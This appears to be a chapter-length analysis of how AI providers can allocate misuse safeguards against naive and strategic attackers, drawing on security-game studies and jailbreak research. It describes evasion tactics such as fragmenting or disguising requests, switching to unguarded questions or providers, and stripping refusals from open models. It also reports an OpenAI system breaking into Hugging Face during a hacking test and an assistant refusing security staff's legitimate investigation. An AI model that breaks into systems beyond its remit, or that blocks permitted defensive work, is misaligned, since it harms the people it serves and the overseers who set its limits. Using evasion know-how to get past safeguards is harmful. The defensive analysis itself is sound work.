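*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) tested such policies with an online game based on the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport. The player sees eight gates, three of which are guarded, and chooses one to open. For each gate, the screen shows the probability that it is guarded, the reward for opening it if it is not, and the penalty if it is. One gate, for example, has a 59 per cent chance of being guarded, a reward of 8 and a penalty of 3.

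The researchers recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. First, 80 people played 35 games each, and a λ of 0.55 best fit their choices. Other players then faced ten guarding policies for each of seven sets of payoffs, with at least 80 people playing each of the 70 games. Players got no feedback until the end, and each point was worth one cent.

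Perfect rationality mispredicted about two thirds of the choices. Quantal response was no better at predicting individual choices, because its most likely gate is always the one with the highest expected payoff, which is also the gate that perfect rationality predicts. But it better predicted how the choices would spread over all eight gates. On a measure where 0 means a perfect match between predicted and actual shares, quantal response scored 0.22 and perfect rationality 0.76.

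The defender also earned significantly more with the quantal response policy than with the policy for a perfectly rational attacker in six of the seven sets of payoffs, and in all seven earned more than with a policy that guards against the worst possible choice. The quantal response policy also did better than policies based on prospect theory, which assumes that people misjudge probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains. The study extended the same group's 2011 paper, *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, which reported that its new methods beat the leading one of the time.

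The detailed results show how the tie-breaking rule can fail. For one set of payoffs, the policy for a perfectly rational attacker made all eight gates worth about 1 point to the player. The rule assumes that the player then opens the gate that is best for the defender, which would have earned the defender about 5.8 points, but only 11 per cent of players did so. More than a quarter opened a gate that never had a guard, where they were sure to win 1 point. Calculated from the published coverage and choices, the defender's average is slightly below zero with this policy and about 1.4 with the quantal response policy.

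These results favour quantal response, but the conditions suited it. The estimate of λ came from the same seven sets of payoffs, although with different players. The players also saw the exact probability of a guard at every gate, and no attacker on a chatbot has equivalent information. Yang and colleagues caution that real security settings will differ from their game both in how decisions are presented and in who makes them.

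### What attackers notice

In the same study, Yang and colleagues drew on the idea that extreme options attract people, and assumed that the least guarded gate would tempt players more than its expected payoff could explain. They added a term for this attraction to the formula and tested the new policy on four further sets of payoffs. It did significantly better than the old policy in the two sets where the defender had most to lose at the least guarded gate, and made no clear difference in the other two.

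Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, went further and dropped expected payoffs altogether. They kept the logit formula but replaced the expected payoff of each target with a weighted sum of what the player sees on the screen:

subjective utility = w₁ × coverage + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty

Subjective utility quantal response scores each target by a weighted sum of its coverage, reward and penalty, whereas an expected payoff multiplies the reward by the chance of success. From the choices of 33 people in 10 games, Nguyen and colleagues estimated weights of −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty (penalties are negative numbers). With these weights, ten percentage points of extra coverage deterred players about as much as a 2.7-point cut in reward.

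They then tested whether each model's predictions were statistically consistent with people's choices in 100 other sets of payoffs. Ordinary quantal response passed in 8 per cent of them and the new model in 51 per cent. Adding the defender's reward and penalty to the sum lowered the new model's pass rate to 44 per cent, which suggests that players paid little attention to what the defender stood to lose.

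Policies based on the new model also earned more than MATCH, a method that had previously beaten ordinary quantal response. Pita, John and colleagues designed MATCH, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, to limit the damage from an attacker's mistakes without modelling those mistakes. In 22 new sets of payoffs, the subjective utility policy did significantly better than MATCH in 13 and significantly worse in one.

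Online workers are a poor stand-in for committed attackers, so Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 27 security intelligence experts, all current or former members of an elite unit of the Israeli Intelligence Corps. The experts were somewhat more rational than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77, but still fell well short of perfect best responses. The subjective utility policy, using weights learned from the online workers, earned the defender more than the perfect-rationality policy in all 22 sets of payoffs, significantly so in 19. Its lead over MATCH was smaller than it had been with the online workers, with six significant wins and three losses.

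The estimates changed again in a larger game with 24 targets and nine guards. With the old weights, the policy had eight significant wins over MATCH and three losses. After the researchers re-estimated the weights from 388 choices in that game, it had 11 wins and one loss. The weight on coverage grew in magnitude from −9.85 to −15.29. A provider could therefore expect coverage to matter most to its attackers, as it did in every group, but would have to estimate the size of the effect from its own data.

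### Patrols in Boston harbour

Since April 2011, the Coast Guard has used a quantal response model to schedule patrols in the port of Boston. The model is part of PROTECT, a system described in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (Shieh, An et al., 2012). PROTECT treats the port as a Stackelberg game against terrorists who watch the patrols before they attack. A risk analysis company estimated the loss of money and life from an attack on each target. The program then calculates how often boats should visit each area and what they should do there, and draws the schedules at random.

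Earlier systems of this kind assumed a perfectly rational attacker. The designers of PROTECT switched to quantal response after comments from Coast Guard headquarters and a team of mock attackers, but they had no attacks from which to estimate λ. Coast Guard experts ruled out both a random and a perfectly rational attacker, and the designers settled on a range from 0.5 to 4. At 4, the attacker in the Boston model already concentrates on a single target. The designers picked 1.5, the value that gave the defender the best average result over the range. Shieh and colleagues say that choosing λ remains a complex issue.

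Before PROTECT, patrols dropped on one day of the week and peaked on another, and boats visited some high-value areas often on some days and rarely on others. Afterwards, the weekly dip disappeared, and the more valuable areas got more visits throughout the week. The mock attackers judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also reported more illicit activity in the port, with no increase in boats or staff.

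None of this shows that quantal response describes terrorists well. The mock attackers had also given the crews better patrol guidance, so the improvement wasn't due to PROTECT alone. A policy built for a perfectly rational attacker would also have removed the weekly pattern. The Coast Guard nevertheless considered PROTECT a success. According to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*, New York adopted it in early 2012, and the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach followed.

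Unlike the Coast Guard, a provider faces enough attempts at misuse that it could, in principle, estimate λ from its own attackers.

### If the provider raised coverage of the direct route

The accounts differ most in what they predict when the provider changes its policy. Suppose the provider moves coverage from route B to route A. The table gives the share of attackers who would take A at each level of coverage. The subjective utility column uses the weights from the eight-gate game, so its figures are only illustrative. The cognitive hierarchy column uses the population from the earlier calculation, with an average level of 1.5, and assumes that attackers don't find out about the change.

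| Coverage of A | Perfect best response | Quantal response (λ = 0.5) | Subjective utility | Cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 73% | 81% | 54% |
| 60% | 100% | 55% | 38% | 54% |
| 70% | 0% | 35% | 8% | 54% |
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 1% | 54% |

Perfect best responders all switch away from A at once, when its coverage passes 62.5 per cent. Under quantal response, attackers leave A gradually as its coverage rises. With the subjective utility weights they leave sooner, and half have left by about 57.5 per cent coverage, because coverage has a large weight in the utility sum. In the cognitive hierarchy model no attackers switch, because they respond to the policy they imagine the provider has rather than its actual policy.

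These differences can reverse the advice. If the provider raises coverage of A from 70 to 80 per cent, its loss in the cognitive hierarchy model falls from 3.56 to 3.30, because the attackers stay where they are and the provider stops more of them. The same change raises the loss from about 3.8 to 4.25 under quantal response, and from 4.2 to 4.8 against perfect best responders.

A provider that never changes its policy may be unable to tell whether the quantal response model or the cognitive hierarchy model is right. At 60 per cent coverage, the first predicts that 55 per cent of attackers choose A and the second predicts 54 per cent, a difference that would take thousands of attempts to detect. Raising coverage to 80 per cent would make the difference much easier to detect, because the predictions would then be 20 and 54 per cent.

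The comparison is harder if attackers do find out about the new policy. Yang and colleagues left level-k reasoning out of their models because an attacker who can see the policy doesn't need to guess what the defender is thinking. Level-0 attackers would presumably carry on as before and everyone at a higher level would take the better route, so the population would again consist of just two types, naive and strategic.

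Such a mixture can look exactly like quantal response. In the cognitive hierarchy population, 22 per cent of attackers are at level 0, and nine tenths of those take A. If everyone else sees the policy and responds perfectly, 20 per cent of all attackers take A at 80 per cent coverage. Quantal response with λ = 0.5 gives the same figure, although in that model every attacker is alike and occasionally makes mistakes.

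Observing attackers at a second level of coverage would distinguish the mixture from quantal response. At 70 per cent coverage, 20 per cent of attackers still choose A under the mixture, compared with 35 per cent under quantal response. At 90 per cent, the figures are 20 and 10 per cent. If the provider can link each attacker's attempts, it can also distinguish the two by following individuals. Under the mixture, the same people keep asking outright, whereas under quantal response anyone might do so on any attempt.

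Such tests work only if coverage is the main thing that changes. If a new jailbreak for route B spreads online in the week the provider tightens its checks on route A, attackers will move to B whether or not they have noticed the checks. The provider could reduce this problem by repeating its changes at randomly chosen times. It would also need to know about attempts that got through, since the ones it stops come disproportionately from the route it guards more heavily.

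## What each safeguard does to naive and strategic attackers

So far, coverage has been a single quantity that the provider can move between routes. In practice it comes from several safeguards that work differently and draw different responses from attackers. Someone who meets a refusal may give up, try the same thing again or look for another route. A safeguard that makes most people give up is worth far more than one that sends them to another route, although the provider may count the same number of blocked requests in both cases.

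### Refusal training and classifiers

Refusal training teaches a model, before its public release, to decline requests that might help someone cause serious harm. It adds no separate check that would slow each answer, and it stops naive attackers who ask outright and give up when refused.

Refusal training does much less against people who use jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested several versions of a Claude model on a random sample of requests from people who were trying to jailbreak it. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16 per cent of the requests, and the version with refusal training to about 14 per cent. Even the first figure is low, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards.

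Classifiers can block harmful content that the model lets through. Sharma and colleagues, who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, started with a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They used a language model to generate example requests and answers of each kind, then translated and reworded the examples and recast them as known jailbreaks. They trained one classifier on these examples to judge requests, and another to judge an answer as the model writes it and stop it partway if necessary. On the same sample, the first classifier alone reduced harmful answers from 14 to 2 per cent, and the two together reduced them to 0.5 per cent.

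An attacker who wants to beat both classifiers has to disguise the answer as well as the question. This pushes strategic attackers towards something like the indirect route in the example, where success is worth less. To measure how much less, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions, first plainly and then disguised in two ways that attackers had used. Its accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one disguise and 32 per cent with the other. The example's values of 10 for the direct route and 6 for the indirect one are therefore plausible. But the large difference between the two disguises worries Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that attackers can find others that reduce accuracy less.

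Classifiers wrongly refuse some honest users, most often those whose work resembles a forbidden subject. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

### Thousands of hours of attempts

Sharma and colleagues wanted to stop non-experts from getting expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They reason that non-experts can't check the model's answers and so need reliable, detailed help with nearly every step of a long process. Only a universal jailbreak, which works on the vast majority of questions in a subject, would provide that. So the researchers set out to see whether anyone could find one.

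The researchers invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They received ten forbidden questions and a description of how the system worked. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it got the system to answer, and paid out $95,000 in all. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The researchers estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

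None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

An attacker who needs detailed answers at ten independent steps, and has a 60 per cent chance of getting each, has only about a 0.6 per cent chance of getting all ten. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that the classifiers could reduce the help available by several orders of magnitude. They call the calculation illustrative because real steps are not independent or equally hard.

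The calculation doesn't apply to the trained chemist who is missing one step, because that person needs only one answer. The questions varied widely in difficulty. Only four reports contained an answer to the most resistant question, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest. A test for universal jailbreaks can therefore show good protection against novices but give the provider little information about protection against an expert with a single gap.

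The participants also behaved much as strategic attackers would. They knew the design of the system, and the best of them seldom attacked the classifiers directly. Some reworded questions until they seemed innocent, and others drew out very long answers that scored points through volume. Sharma and colleagues conclude that attackers target the weakest component, which in this case was the scoring method. They judged many of the high-scoring answers much less useful than an unguarded model's.

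The prototype would have been unusable as a product, because it refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version, aimed only at chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent. In automated tests it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. When the researchers applied the same improvements to the prototype's broader range of subjects, they measured a false-positive rate of about 1.7 per cent, which is the better figure to compare with the prototype's 44 per cent.

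Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public trial in February 2025 in which people got further. For a week, anyone could try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline universal.

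The trial was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could have investigated the accounts that repeatedly triggered them.

### The classifiers of 2026

The original classifiers examined the question and the answer separately. Attackers exploited this by breaking a request into scattered, harmless-looking fragments, or by having the model write an answer that made sense only alongside the question. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It was more robust but used 50% more compute, so they looked for more efficient designs.

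Their final system works in two stages. A linear probe, which uses very little compute, checks the model's internal calculations during every conversation. If the probe flags something suspicious, a larger classifier examines the exchange and the system combines the two scores. About 5.5 per cent of traffic reaches the second stage. Because the first stage only passes conversations on, it can flag many honest users without refusing them.

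Testers tried to get each design to answer eight forbidden questions. In the table, a high-risk find is an attack that got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Testers' queries | High-risk finds | Finds per 100,000 queries | Refusals in normal traffic | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
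| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system looks best, but one find is weak evidence. If it were no better than the earlier design, 198,000 queries would produce about four finds on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. This calculation treats each query as an independent attempt, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because testers build on their earlier work. The reduction in computation is much clearer.

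Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent that Sharma and colleagues reported. Their own measurement of the earlier design, 0.073 per cent, is a fairer baseline and shows a smaller improvement. Still, the rates are now low enough to change the provider's problem. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, as in the earlier illustration, a refusal rate of 44 per cent means 4,400 refusals for every malicious request, while a rate of 0.05 per cent means five.

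The testers in the table worked for bounties. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that had no probe, using automated tools and substantial effort. Better classifiers seem to have reduced the number of people who can get through, but some still can.

OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage screens for a subject instead of a jailbreak. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, for example, and a more compute-intensive check runs only if it does. Naive attackers who name the subject will trigger the first stage, and so will honest biologists. An attacker who hides the subject avoids the second stage.

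### Bans, identity checks and access tiers

Refusals and classifier decisions are based on a single conversation, while a ban is based on an account's history. Bans are therefore a good defence against an attacker who sends the same refused request every day with a few words changed.

A strategic attacker can work around this safeguard by spreading attempts over several accounts or burying them in ordinary use. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes an example. Anthropic reported that Chinese AI companies had sent its models huge numbers of queries to train their own models on the answers. The companies hid the source behind networks of intermediaries and mixed in innocuous queries.

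A ban sets an attacker back only by what it takes to open another account, so Clymer and colleagues pair bans with identity checks. To measure the two together, they propose that testers who attack the main safeguards keep their accounts but are told when they would have been banned. A separate team finds out how long it takes to get round the identity checks, and experts estimate the time for illegal methods that testers can't use. The provider then adds the time needed to replace each lost account to the tester's score. If a new account takes three days to obtain and a tester would have lost five, the provider adds 15 days to the time that tester's attack took.

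Persistence is a poor sign of malice, however. Rescorla points out that AI systems sometimes refuse innocent requests, which encourages honest users to try again with more persuasive wording. Their accounts may then look like an attacker's. Identity checks also deter people who lack the right documents or don't want their name attached to a medical or legal question.

With access tiers, the provider offers a more capable or less restricted version of the system to people whose identity and work it has verified, and a more restricted version to everyone else. Clymer and colleagues give the example of university virologists, who need information that the provider wouldn't want to give to the public. The provider can tighten the safeguards on the public version without shutting those researchers out.

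Access tiers should stop most naive attackers, who have no credentials to show. Strategic attackers have a reason to borrow, buy or steal a verified account, so the checks on verified users can't be much weaker than those on the public. Tiers also don't stop an attacker who works in the field, unless the provider keeps monitoring conversations after verification. Among honest users, tiers mainly burden students, independent researchers and others with no institution to vouch for them.

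### Jailbreak bounties and rapid patching

The remaining safeguards act on jailbreaks after someone has found them. Under a bounty scheme, the provider pays people to report jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues imagine a provider that also buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice might spend. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

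The provider then adds each known jailbreak to the training data for the model and its classifiers, which it updates every 24 hours. Bounties and patching target attackers who copy jailbreaks instead of inventing them. They offer less protection against someone who finds a jailbreak and tells nobody, although an output classifier may still detect its use. Bounties don't inconvenience honest users, but a hasty patch might if the updated classifier starts to block innocent requests that resemble the jailbreak.

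Ordinary testing can miss the value of patching. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak can use it on every forbidden question before the next update, but Clymer and colleagues assume that a real novice could use only about three answers a day. They therefore suggest patching during tests after every three answered questions or 24 hours, whichever comes first. When jailbreaks are rare, the provider can also edit each one into several variants and give them to different testers to try against the safeguards.

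Clymer and colleagues also simulated a universal jailbreak that defeated the safeguards overnight. With their example figures, the yearly risk took three months to cross the provider's limit, because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. A provider that responded within one month would be in time. They acknowledge that a month would be far too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

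### Turning delay into an estimate of risk

All these safeguards slow attackers down, so time is a convenient common measure. Clymer and colleagues use it in their uplift model. Uplift is the extra harm attackers are expected to cause because the AI system is available.

The model starts with the time that attackers are willing to invest. Experts estimate a distribution, f(t), in which some attackers give up after a few weeks and others continue for months. They then estimate p(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it. There are separate curves for a world without the AI system, for the system without safeguards and for the system with them. In each case, the expected yearly harm is

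R = a × D × ∫ p(t) × f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a success. The integral averages the chance of success over all the attackers. Uplift is R with the guarded system minus R with no system. (The paper's formula for the case with no system contains the curve for the unguarded one, apparently by mistake.)

Tests supply the remaining curve. Each tester works through a set of harmful requests that experts have chosen, and the provider records how long they spend evading safeguards. Let E(r) be the total evasion time for r requests, and let Q be the number of requests per week that an attacker would make if nothing stood in the way. The success curve for the guarded system then follows from the curve for the unguarded one:

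p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

An attacker who has had r requests answered has made the same progress with or without safeguards. Safeguards make that progress take E(r) longer, so the equation shifts each point on the success curve to a later time.

Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, of which 80 last four weeks and 20 last 20 weeks. Nobody can succeed without the AI system. With the unguarded system, attackers make ten requests a week, and each week of work adds two percentage points to their chance of success. The short attempts then succeed 8 per cent of the time and the long ones 40 per cent, which gives 6.4 + 8 = 14.4 expected successes a year.

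Now suppose that safeguards delay an attacker by four weeks before the first useful answer, and by a tenth of a week for every request. The short attempts end before the attacker obtains anything. In 20 weeks, a patient attacker gets 80 requests answered, since 80/10 + 4 + 80/10 = 20. Those requests would have taken eight weeks without safeguards, so the chance of success is 16 per cent. Expected successes fall to 20 × 0.16 = 3.2 a year.

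All the remaining harm comes from the attackers who persist longest. Attackers in the model differ only in how much time they spend, so two people who each spend 20 weeks have the same chance of success, even if one repeats plain requests and the other studies which requests the provider checks.

### An attacker who changes the question

Clymer and colleagues list their model's assumptions, and say that some are false but that a provider can make all of them cautious. One assumption is that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unguarded system, but take longer.

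This assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because the testers have more freedom than the attackers in the model. Testers can reword a request, split it up, start with the easiest one on the list or look for jailbreaks online. If a disguise works, a good tester will find it and E(r) will be shorter. The evaluation therefore allows for attackers who find a better way to ask the same question.

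It doesn't allow for attackers who switch to a different question. In the example, suppose a strategic attacker drops the guarded requests and asks only for general background that no classifier flags. These answers are 60 per cent as useful but involve no delay. The chance of success is then 4.8 per cent after four weeks and 24 per cent after 20 weeks, both higher than the attacker could achieve by trying to get past the safeguards.

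If every attacker did this, there would be 8.6 successes a year instead of the 3.2 that the model predicts. If a fifth of each group did, there would be about 4.3. More testing on the original list wouldn't reveal the error, because the new requests aren't on it. The provider would have to ask its experts what an attacker might request after learning that the obvious questions are blocked.

The model also assumes that attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain nothing from more. But an attacker who knows that the provider patches jailbreaks daily has a strong reason to save up questions and ask them all at once.

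Some of the model's other assumptions err in the opposite direction. The testers are supposed to be more competent than the novices they stand in for, and real attackers need their answers in a useful order. The model may therefore overstate the danger from naive attackers and understate the danger from strategic ones. That would be a problem for a provider deciding how to divide its defences between them.

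### How long experts take

The most useful public measurements of evasion time come from the AI Security Institute, which tries to break new models before and after release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that, for certain kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed 40-fold. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the same change as a rise from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. The Institute has still found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

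The improvement is uneven across providers and subjects. Xander Davies, who leads the Institute's red team, said in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that his team took about 30 minutes to break the latest models from some providers and about five hours to break those from others. Requests outside the few subjects that companies defend most heavily took about ten minutes. Davies attributed the gap between subjects to companies deliberately investing in guarding against certain kinds of misuse.

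A strategic attacker could exploit both differences by changing provider or subject. Changing provider is probably easier for someone with a fixed aim. A person who wants help with a weapon gains nothing from getting a model to produce abusive text in ten minutes, but a fraudster may be content with whichever kind of fraud is least guarded.

More recent figures are of the same order. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. In another test, on a system the newspaper didn't name, the team used a program to send the model thousands of questions until it complied.

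These times are hard to compare with those from Anthropic's bounty programmes, because the systems, questions and testers were all different. Cunningham and colleagues report an average of 27 hours for the universal jailbreaks found in the earlier design, and 100 hours for the only one found in the exchange classifier.

It is also unclear how long a novice would need to do what took an expert six hours. The uplift example assumed four weeks before the first useful answer. If it took only six hours, someone who had set aside 20 weeks would hardly be delayed, and even the four-week attackers would have time to use the answers. A novice working alone would presumably need much longer than a professional team with custom software, but one who obtained a finished jailbreak might need only minutes.

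### When the attacker can use another model

In a working draft of July 2026, Rescorla argues that it isn't practical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users. He thinks safeguards are modestly effective on hosted models, which run on the provider's computers. But attackers can also use open-weight models, which they can download and run on their own machines.

Someone who runs a model privately can leave out the classifiers and has no account for a provider to ban. Refusal training is part of the model itself, but people can remove it with further training and little loss of ability. Rescorla notes that versions with the refusals removed are already widely available. A developer also cannot recall a model after releasing it. Rescorla concludes that, at best, well-funded attackers will have to supply their own computing power and accept somewhat weaker results.

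Rescorla uses "sophisticated" mainly to mean skilled or well funded, and he says that attackers with money won't need expertise in AI. His argument therefore doesn't depend on how deeply attackers reason. An attacker who knows that open models exist can download one without having any theory about the provider's checks.

Suppose the two-route example also includes an open model, which the provider can't cover and which is worth 5 to an attacker. The balanced split makes both of the provider's own routes worth 3.75, so strategic attackers switch to the open model. They no longer cause harm on the provider's system, but they still gain 5. If the open model were worth only 3, they would stay, and the safeguards would hold their payoff to 3.75, well below 6 or 10.

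The case for safeguards that only make misuse harder depends on that difference. Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models, which are also the best open-weight ones, have historically trailed the leading closed models by six months to a year, though some recent ones are competitive on certain tasks. As long as there is a gap, safeguards on the leading models delay attackers' access to the newest abilities. They also stop people who won't go to the trouble of finding and running another model, and the uplift example suggests how much this can matter when most attempts are short.

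Rescorla accepts a version of this argument for sexually explicit fakes. He expects that if mainstream platforms enforce their rules, production will become much harder and volume may fall a good deal. But he also cites research finding that when Mr. Deepfakes, a site for such material, closed, activity moved to other sites and did not decrease overall. Making misuse harder on one platform may achieve little when the alternatives are just as convenient.

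For more serious harms, he recommends putting most of the effort outside the AI system. Governments can restrict the materials for chemical and biological weapons and watch for attempts to buy them. In computer security, he would prioritize protecting hospitals, power systems and widely used open-source software. Providers can keep their safeguards alongside these measures, but the measures limit how much harm providers can expect to prevent by adding more safeguards.

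### When safeguards stop the defenders

Honest users sometimes switch to open models too. In July 2026, an OpenAI system that had been taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for millions of developers. Milner and Weinberger report in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don’t have* that Hugging Face's security staff asked an AI assistant to help them investigate, but it refused because the commands and malicious software they needed to examine looked too much like an attack.

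The staff turned to an open model on their own computers. It helped them reconstruct more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions in a few hours, which might otherwise have taken days. It also let them keep stolen passwords and other evidence inside the company.

Milner and Weinberger work for a security company, and their opinion piece is a second-hand account written to argue a point. Their explanation of the refusal is still plausible. Investigators have to read malicious code and repeat an intruder's steps, and their requests often differ from an attacker's only in who is asking and which computers they are responsible for. A classifier that receives only the text can't detect those differences.

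Average refusal rates don't show this kind of harm. Even when the average is 0.05 per cent, security staff dealing with a break-in may have most of their requests refused, just when delay does the most damage. A provider that weighed every wrong refusal equally would treat their requests as no more important than questions asked out of idle curiosity.

Milner and Weinberger oppose removing the safeguards, since a model that explains an attack to a researcher could also help an attacker improve it. They would like safeguards to take account of the user, the setting and the user's authority, but concede that no single signal proves good intent. A strategic attacker could claim to be investigating a break-in, so any exemption for emergencies would have to rest on checks the provider had made beforehand, as in an access tier. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model vetted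 and ready on their own machines before an incident begins.

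## Dividing safeguards across a mixed population

A safeguard that stops naive attackers may do little against strategic ones, and it may also turn away honest users. A provider has to weigh these effects when it sets its coverage. This problem can be solved exactly in the two-route example, where the provider should guard the direct route completely unless more than about 58 per cent of attackers respond to the policy.

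### The quantity to minimise

Suppose attackers come in several types, which may differ in how they reason, what they want and how much harm they would do. A safeguard policy, c, sets the coverage of every route. The provider's expected loss per attacker is

Σₜ pₜ × [Σᵢ aₜᵢ(c) × (1 − cᵢ) × hₜᵢ] + K(c)

Here pₜ is the share of attackers who belong to type t, and aₜᵢ(c) is the probability that one of them takes route i. The chance of getting through is 1 − cᵢ, and hₜᵢ is the harm that follows. K(c) is the cost to honest users, divided by the number of attackers. The provider chooses c to make the total as small as possible within its budget:

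Σᵢ wᵢ × cᵢ ≤ B

where wᵢ is the price of full coverage on route i and B is the budget. A provider with separate limits on reviewers' time and computing power has one such constraint for each.

The attacker models in the earlier sections differ only in aₜᵢ(c). For a level-0 attacker, it is a fixed number, such as 0.9 for the direct route. It is also fixed for a level-2 attacker who can't see the policy, because that attacker responds to an imagined provider. For a perfect best responder, it is 1 on the most valuable route and 0 elsewhere. Under quantal response, it follows the logit formula.

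### The best split in the two-route example

Suppose a share q of attackers see the policy and take the better route. The rest are level-0 attackers, who take the direct route, A, 90 per cent of the time whatever the provider does. If c is the coverage of A, level-0 attackers cost the provider 9 − 8.4c each, and strategic attackers cost it 10 × (1 − c) or 6c, whichever is larger. The expected loss is

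(1 − q) × (9 − 8.4c) + q × max[10 × (1 − c), 6c]

While c is below 0.625, strategic attackers also use route A, so raising c reduces the loss from every attacker. Above 0.625, they use route B, the indirect route. Each percentage point of coverage the provider then moves from B to A lowers the loss by 0.084 per level-0 attacker and raises it by 0.06 per strategic attacker. The move reduces the total loss if 8.4 × (1 − q) is greater than 6q, so q must be below 8.4 ÷ 14.4, or about 58 per cent.

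Below that share, the provider should cover A fully, losing 0.6 + 5.4q per attacker. Above it, the provider should use the balanced split, c = 0.625, losing 3.75. The threshold depends slightly on what the level-0 attackers choose, and would be 62.5 per cent if they all took A.

It depends much more on how much harm each type does. Strategic attackers aren't necessarily more skilled, but some of them may be, and a provider may fear them more for that reason. If each does m times as much harm as a level-0 attacker on the same route, the provider should switch to the balanced split when

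m × q ÷ (1 − q) = 1.4

For m = 10, this gives a q of about 12 per cent. If 20 per cent of attackers were strategic, guarding only the direct route would lose about 12.5 per attacker, compared with 10.5 for the balanced split.

Including the burden on honest users in K(c) can move the threshold the other way. So far K(c) has been zero, and the 100 per cent limit has stood in for that burden. Checks on disguised requests probably catch more novelists and researchers than checks on plain ones do. Suppose the burden from covering B rises in proportion to coverage, reaching 2 per attacker at full coverage, and covering A imposes none. The balanced split then adds a burden of 0.75, and the threshold for equally harmful attackers rises from 58 to 72 per cent.

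### Why the policy jumps

As q rises, the best policy jumps from full coverage of A to 62.5 per cent rather than falling gradually. Between those two levels, every percentage point of coverage moved brings the same gain and the same loss as any other, so if moving the first point is worthwhile, moving the rest is too.

At the threshold, every level of coverage between 62.5 and 100 per cent gives the same loss. A provider whose estimate of q rose from 57 to 60 per cent would therefore move more than a third of its total coverage for a gain of less than 0.1 per attacker.

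Real safeguards probably have diminishing returns: the first hours of review on a route catch the obvious attempts, and later hours catch fewer. Suppose that spending a share x of the budget on a route leaves an attacker with a chance of (1 − x)² of getting through. Half the budget then stops 75 per cent of attempts on that route, and the other half stops the remaining 25 per cent. The best share to spend on A, for attackers who all do equal harm, becomes

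x = 18 × (1 − q) ÷ (19.2 − 7.2q)

until q reaches about 51 per cent, and stays at about 56 per cent of the budget after that.

| Strategic share, q | Best coverage of A | Best coverage of A if strategic attackers do ten times the harm | Best share of the budget for A with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| 20% | 100% | 62.5% | 81% |
| 40% | 100% | 62.5% | 66% |
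| 60% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 56% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 56% |

With diminishing returns, the policy changes smoothly, and the provider puts some review time into B even when no attackers are strategic, because a tenth of level-0 attackers go there anyway. A provider whose calculations show a jump should therefore check whether they assume that the last hour of review is as useful as the first.

### One policy for several types

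Game theorists would call this problem a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The provider knows how likely each type of attacker is, but commits to one policy without knowing which type it will meet. Each type sees the policy and chooses its best response. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) credits the economist John Harsanyi with the idea of types, which determine each player's payoffs and beliefs.

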